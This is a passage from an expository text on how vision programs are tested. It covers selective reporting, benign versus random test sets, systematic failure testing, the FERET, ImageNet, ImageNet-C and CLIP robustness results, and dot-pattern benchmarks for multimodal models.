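The limits in the table apply only to pictures drawn at random, and a researcher can easily break that condition without meaning to mislead anyone. If a program fails on half of all pictures, and its author tries ten and prints three, then about 95 per cent of the time the author will have at least three successes to print.

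Repairing a program has a similar effect. A researcher who changes a program until it handles all 20 pictures will report 20 successes out of 20, however the program would do on a new picture. The Massachusetts group refined its schemas this way, which is sensible, but it would then need new pictures to measure how well the schemas worked.

Pictures can also be too similar to count as separate evidence. If all 20 show the same blocks under the same lamp, they tell us little more than one picture would about how the program will handle other blocks or lighting.

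### Pictures outside the assumed world

Suppose that 85 per cent of the pictures a program receives satisfy its assumptions and 15 per cent do not. It fails on 2 per cent of the first group and on all of the second. Its overall failure rate is

0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 100% = 16.7%.

A benign test includes only pictures that satisfy the program's assumptions, so it will show a failure rate of about 2 per cent. Using 1,000 pictures of the same kind would only narrow the estimate to between about 1 and 3 per cent, still far below the true rate. But a random sample of only 20 pictures from actual use would include at least one failure about 97 per cent of the time.

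Benign tests can also lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. If they halve the failure rate inside the assumed world, the rate on the benign test falls from 2 to 1 per cent, but the overall rate falls only from 16.7 to about 15.9 per cent. If they instead extend the program to cover a third of the pictures that used to lie outside that world, and it fails on 2 per cent of those too, the overall rate falls to 11.8 per cent, while the rate on the benign test stays at 2 per cent.

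Tests on easy pictures can still be useful. Haralick explained that the field had long accepted demonstrations because the interesting question was whether a program could do a task at all. One success can answer that, provided the picture is not trivial and the author did not write the program around it. Failure on an easy picture is also informative, because nobody can blame it on unusual content. For example, the wedge sitting on a block exposed a fault in how Roberts's program searched.

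Hand-written rules can sometimes be proved correct inside the assumed world, which makes testing there unnecessary. Waltz's filter provably never deletes the correct labelling of a drawing that meets its assumptions, and testing a sample could not establish that for every such drawing. But no proof about the filter can establish how often a real line finder will produce such a drawing. That frequency matters because, in the calculation above, the 15 per cent of pictures outside the assumed world accounted for nearly all the failures.

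### Testing for failure

Haralick wanted researchers to look for failures deliberately. A sound program should give perfect output on perfect data, so he thought measuring its performance there was "not interesting". He proposed that researchers first describe the ideal pictures and how imperfections arise in them, and define a numerical score for how much the program's answer differs from the right one. They would then vary the imperfections systematically and record how the score changes.

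He distinguished small disturbances that affect all the data, such as camera noise that shifts every line slightly, from large ones that affect only a small part of it, such as an object that hides part of a line. Methods that handle small disturbances everywhere almost perfectly often fail when a few large ones occur. Waltz filtering failed in this way on the cube with one missing line.

Testing every combination of conditions would take too many pictures. Five levels of lighting, five object sizes and five orientations make 125 combinations. Haralick suggested a Latin square, which would need only 25 pictures here. It pairs each level of lighting once with each size and once with each orientation, and each size once with each orientation. A researcher who took 25 convenient photographs instead might never try a small object in dim light.

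Haralick also wanted programs to estimate whether their own answers were reliable, and he proposed measuring how often they accepted a bad answer or rejected a good one. Förstner proposed similar "traffic light programs", in which green would mean that the answer is correct, yellow that someone should check it, and red that the program has no answer or a wrong one. SEE and POPEYE had no signal to show whether their answers were reliable.

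Förstner listed common objections to systematic testing. One was that every application has different needs, so no single score can rank the methods. He answered that the user should choose the standard. If q is the quality of a result, the user specifies a minimum quality q₀ and a probability P₀, and accepts a method if

P(q > q₀) > P₀

for the kind of images the application produces. The method's developer should report how quality depends on the images, so that someone with an unforeseen application can still make this choice.

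Another objection was that the mathematical models used in testing are wrong. Förstner accepted that all models are wrong in a strict sense but thought a model only had to be good enough for the task. This answer works if the tester can find out how wrong the model is. Random dots were a reasonable model of some kinds of noise in POPEYE's pictures, but testing with them would never have revealed trouble with the long lines made by shadows.

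### Pictures the developers had not seen

Having someone else keep the test pictures can prevent researchers from choosing them or tuning their programs to them. Bowyer and Phillips described the three FERET tests of face recognition, held in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996. The organisers collected a database of faces, gave part of it to researchers for developing their programs, and kept another part for the tests, which became harder over time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran two similar evaluations of programs that read printed and handwritten characters.

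Independent tests required continuing work from people who were not competing, and they could fail for ordinary reasons, such as participants not finishing the work. In one comparison of methods for recovering depth from pairs of images, only three of the five groups did enough of the work to report results.

Large shared collections made such tests routine. The PASCAL object-recognition challenge began in 2005, and the much larger ImageNet challenge in 2010. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on over a million labelled ImageNet photographs, beat its competitors by a wide margin. Researchers then moved quickly from hand-designed methods to trained ones.

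The withheld pictures in such a challenge are new to the program, but the organisers normally collect them in the same way as the training pictures. Training in effect builds in the assumption that new pictures will resemble the training pictures, and the withheld ones do. The test therefore still favours the program, although it is much fairer than a few examples chosen by an author.

### Trained programs on altered pictures

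In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich tested image-recognition networks on damaged pictures. They made the test set, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's standard test photographs at five levels of severity. A widely used network called ResNet-50 recognised about 76 per cent of the original photographs but only about 39 per cent of the damaged ones on average. Between 2012 and 2019, networks had become much more accurate on clean pictures and had also improved on damaged ones, but the gap between the two had hardly shrunk.

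Training a network on damaged pictures helps, but it may help only with the kind of damage used in training. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with one kind of distortion at a time. The networks did better than people on that kind but often failed on others. A network trained on black and white specks did poorly on random grey noise, although the two look much alike to a person. POPEYE was similarly limited, since it was designed to handle missing and extra dots, but its designers knew which kinds of noise they had allowed for.

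In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on new photographs that had not been deliberately damaged, collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The networks ranked in almost the same order, and gains on the old test usually came with gains at least as large on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their networks to the old test, the newest networks should have lost their advantage on the new one.

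Recht and colleagues suggested that their new photographs were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how the team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. Correcting for it explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of brittleness than its size suggests. The correction also shows how much a test score can depend on details of how people select the pictures.

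### Larger and more varied training data

Researchers made much larger gains by training on more varied pictures. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021. It learned from 400 million pictures with text from the web, and could then choose the best description for a new picture without further training. They compared it with a network that had learned from ImageNet and had the same accuracy on ImageNet's own test:

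| Test pictures | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The two programs look equally good on the original, easy test, but one is more than twice as accurate as the other on sketches.

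In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues compared several possible causes of CLIP's improvement, including the size of the training set and the use of text, and concluded that the variety of the training pictures mattered most.

CLIP also failed on some pictures that seem very easy. It recognised only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a 1990s collection that shows each digit on a plain background. A simple statistical method trained on the digits' brightness values did better. Radford and colleagues found almost no pictures resembling these digits in CLIP's training data. They concluded that training CLIP on more kinds of picture had mostly avoided the problem of brittleness rather than solved it.

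### Letters hidden in dots

Some recent tests of multimodal language models resemble POPEYE's task. These models learn from both text and pictures and can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language.

*HueManity* (2025) contains 83,850 images that look like the plates used to test for colour blindness. Each hides two characters, letters or digits, in a pattern of coloured dots. The researchers' software draws the characters in a thick, slanted font on a 900-by-900-pixel square, then makes a dense pattern of dots, with one colour for the characters and another for the background. The researchers chose 25 pairs of colours using a formula for how different two colours look, and checked by eye that people could read the results.

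The researchers tested nine multimodal models. When both characters were digits, the best model scored 33.6 per cent, people scored 100 per cent, and a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained on these patterns scored 96.5 per cent. When letters were included, the scores were 3, 95.6 and 94.5 per cent, respectively.

The multimodal models had learned from far more pictures than ResNet-50 and could describe complicated photographs, so a picture that is easy for people is not necessarily easy for a model with broad training. ResNet-50's high scores came from a favorable test, because the same software made its training and test images. The scores show that the dots contain enough information to identify the characters, but not that ResNet-50 could read the characters if the dots were drawn differently.

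*HueManity* also leaves out familiar words, which were an important help to POPEYE. Its two characters are arbitrary, so a model cannot use one to guess the other. However, colour marks every dot in these images as part of a character or the background, whereas POPEYE had to find broken outlines among stray dots of the same colour. A model that reads one kind of picture may therefore fail on the other.

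Sifan Li, Yujun Cai and Yiwei Wang reported a related failure in *SemVink* (2025). They collected 112 pictures with hidden words or objects, such as a scene whose light and dark areas form a word when seen as a whole. Leading models found the hidden content in at most 5.36 per cent of the pictures, even when told that something might be hidden. After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models found it more than 99 per cent of the time.

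Shrinking a picture removes fine detail and leaves the large shapes, much as squinting does. The models could evidently recognise the hidden words and objects, but the detail in the full-sized pictures stopped them. Looking at POPEYE's dots through a small hole had the opposite effect on people. Shrinking a picture is simple, but a person or program has to recognise that the picture needs it.

Hongcheng Gao and colleagues tried to find the source of such failures in *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025). Their four tasks included reading hidden text and characters made of coloured dots. The models they tested failed on most of the pictures. The models improved rapidly after further training of the part that processes the image, but not after being shown solved examples or after further training of the part that handles language.

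All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have appeared since, and some can enlarge, shrink or recolour a picture before they answer, so the low scores are poor evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can read. The more lasting result is that a small change to the picture, or training on similar pictures, produced large gains. The failures therefore depended on a particular mismatch rather than a general inability to recognise letters.

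### Is success "narrowly bounded by the data used"?

CLIP's trouble with MNIST and the effect of extra training on dot patterns both support Sloman's claim that the data limit what a system can do. CLIP's results on sketches and cartoons show that these limits need not be narrow. But those results do not show whether CLIP could handle unfamiliar kinds of picture, because its 400 million training pictures probably included many sketches and cartoons.

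In a 2024 study, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so CLIP had not merely memorised near-copies of the test pictures.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) trained models on datasets with whole styles removed. One dataset contained only natural photographs, and another contained only renditions such as drawings and paintings. When tested on the style missing from their training, the models did much worse than models trained on both styles. The study concluded that a large part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise came from having examples of the test style in its training data.

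The two studies suggest a more exact version of Sloman's claim, that a trained program can go well beyond the individual pictures in its data but often does much worse on kinds of picture that the data leave out. As training sets include more kinds, fewer of the pictures people ordinarily use will fall outside them. In the earlier calculation, the 15 per cent of pictures outside the assumed world would shrink, but the program could still fail on those that remained. "Narrowly" is therefore a poor description of models trained on much of the web, though "bounded" still fits these results.

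The results do not settle Sloman's larger point about the theories people form. Settling it would require tests in which a model has to work out something about a new kind of picture, not only recognise what is in it.

### Written and learned assumptions

An engineer can start to find out what POPEYE could read by looking at its stored letters and words. SPAM's 600 rules take longer to check, but each one states a condition in terms such as length or distance. ResNet-50 has about 25 million adjustable numbers, and hardly any of them means anything on its own. Researchers can examine what parts of a network respond to, but they still discover most of its assumptions by testing it.

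In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on ImageNet relied heavily on texture. To check, they made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two objects, they went by shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained it on photographs repainted with random textures, its figure rose to 81 per cent.

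The network had learned to recognise objects by their texture, though nobody had programmed that rule, because it worked on the training photographs. Ordinary tests never separated texture from shape, so to expose the assumption, the researchers first had to suspect it and then make pictures that violated it.

People can also miss assumptions that are written into a program, as Guzmán missed SEE's assumption that bodies are convex. But Mackworth could identify it by reasoning alone, because SEE had a few rules about things that people understand.

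The two kinds of program may also fail in different patterns. Tsotsos and colleagues described an experiment by Alexander Andreopoulos and Tsotsos, who photographed unchanging scenes under different lighting. They used many combinations of shutter speed and gain, which amplifies the camera's signal, and tested five hand-designed methods for finding distinctive points or regions. Each method worked well within an orderly range of camera settings, which a manufacturer could print in a product's instructions. The range differed from method to method.

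Yulong Wu and Tsotsos later tested four object detectors, including two based on neural networks, at 64 combinations of camera settings. The results were less orderly. Tsotsos and colleagues then examined COCO, a large collection of photographs used to train many detectors. Nearly 90 per cent of the images with recorded settings had very short exposures and low or moderate light sensitivity. Four detectors trained on COCO reached their usual scores on such images but varied widely at other settings.

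This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The final test used just under 3,000 images with recorded settings, but only about 300 of them covered the less common combinations, about five for each. Scores based on five images would vary widely even if a detector were equally reliable at every setting. The researchers acknowledged that the small numbers and differences in the objects shown might explain part of the pattern.

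They also argued that comparisons on popular collections had been unfair to hand-designed methods, because few of the photographs were taken at settings that suited those methods. This may explain some of the difference in results. But the collections contained photographs that people had taken, so a method that fails on them has limited practical use. The experiments also did not show that hand-designed methods would have won on photographs taken at the settings that suited them best.

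Some researchers try to make a trained program detect when its assumptions have failed. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) describes this as out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising pictures unlike those in the training data, so that the program does not give a confident answer about something unfamiliar. Sloman's monitors had a similar purpose, but a designer could write a monitor for a known assumption, such as all the letters having the same height. A detector for a trained program has to estimate how unfamiliar a picture is without a list of assumptions to check. Researchers can test it only on the unfamiliar pictures they think to try.
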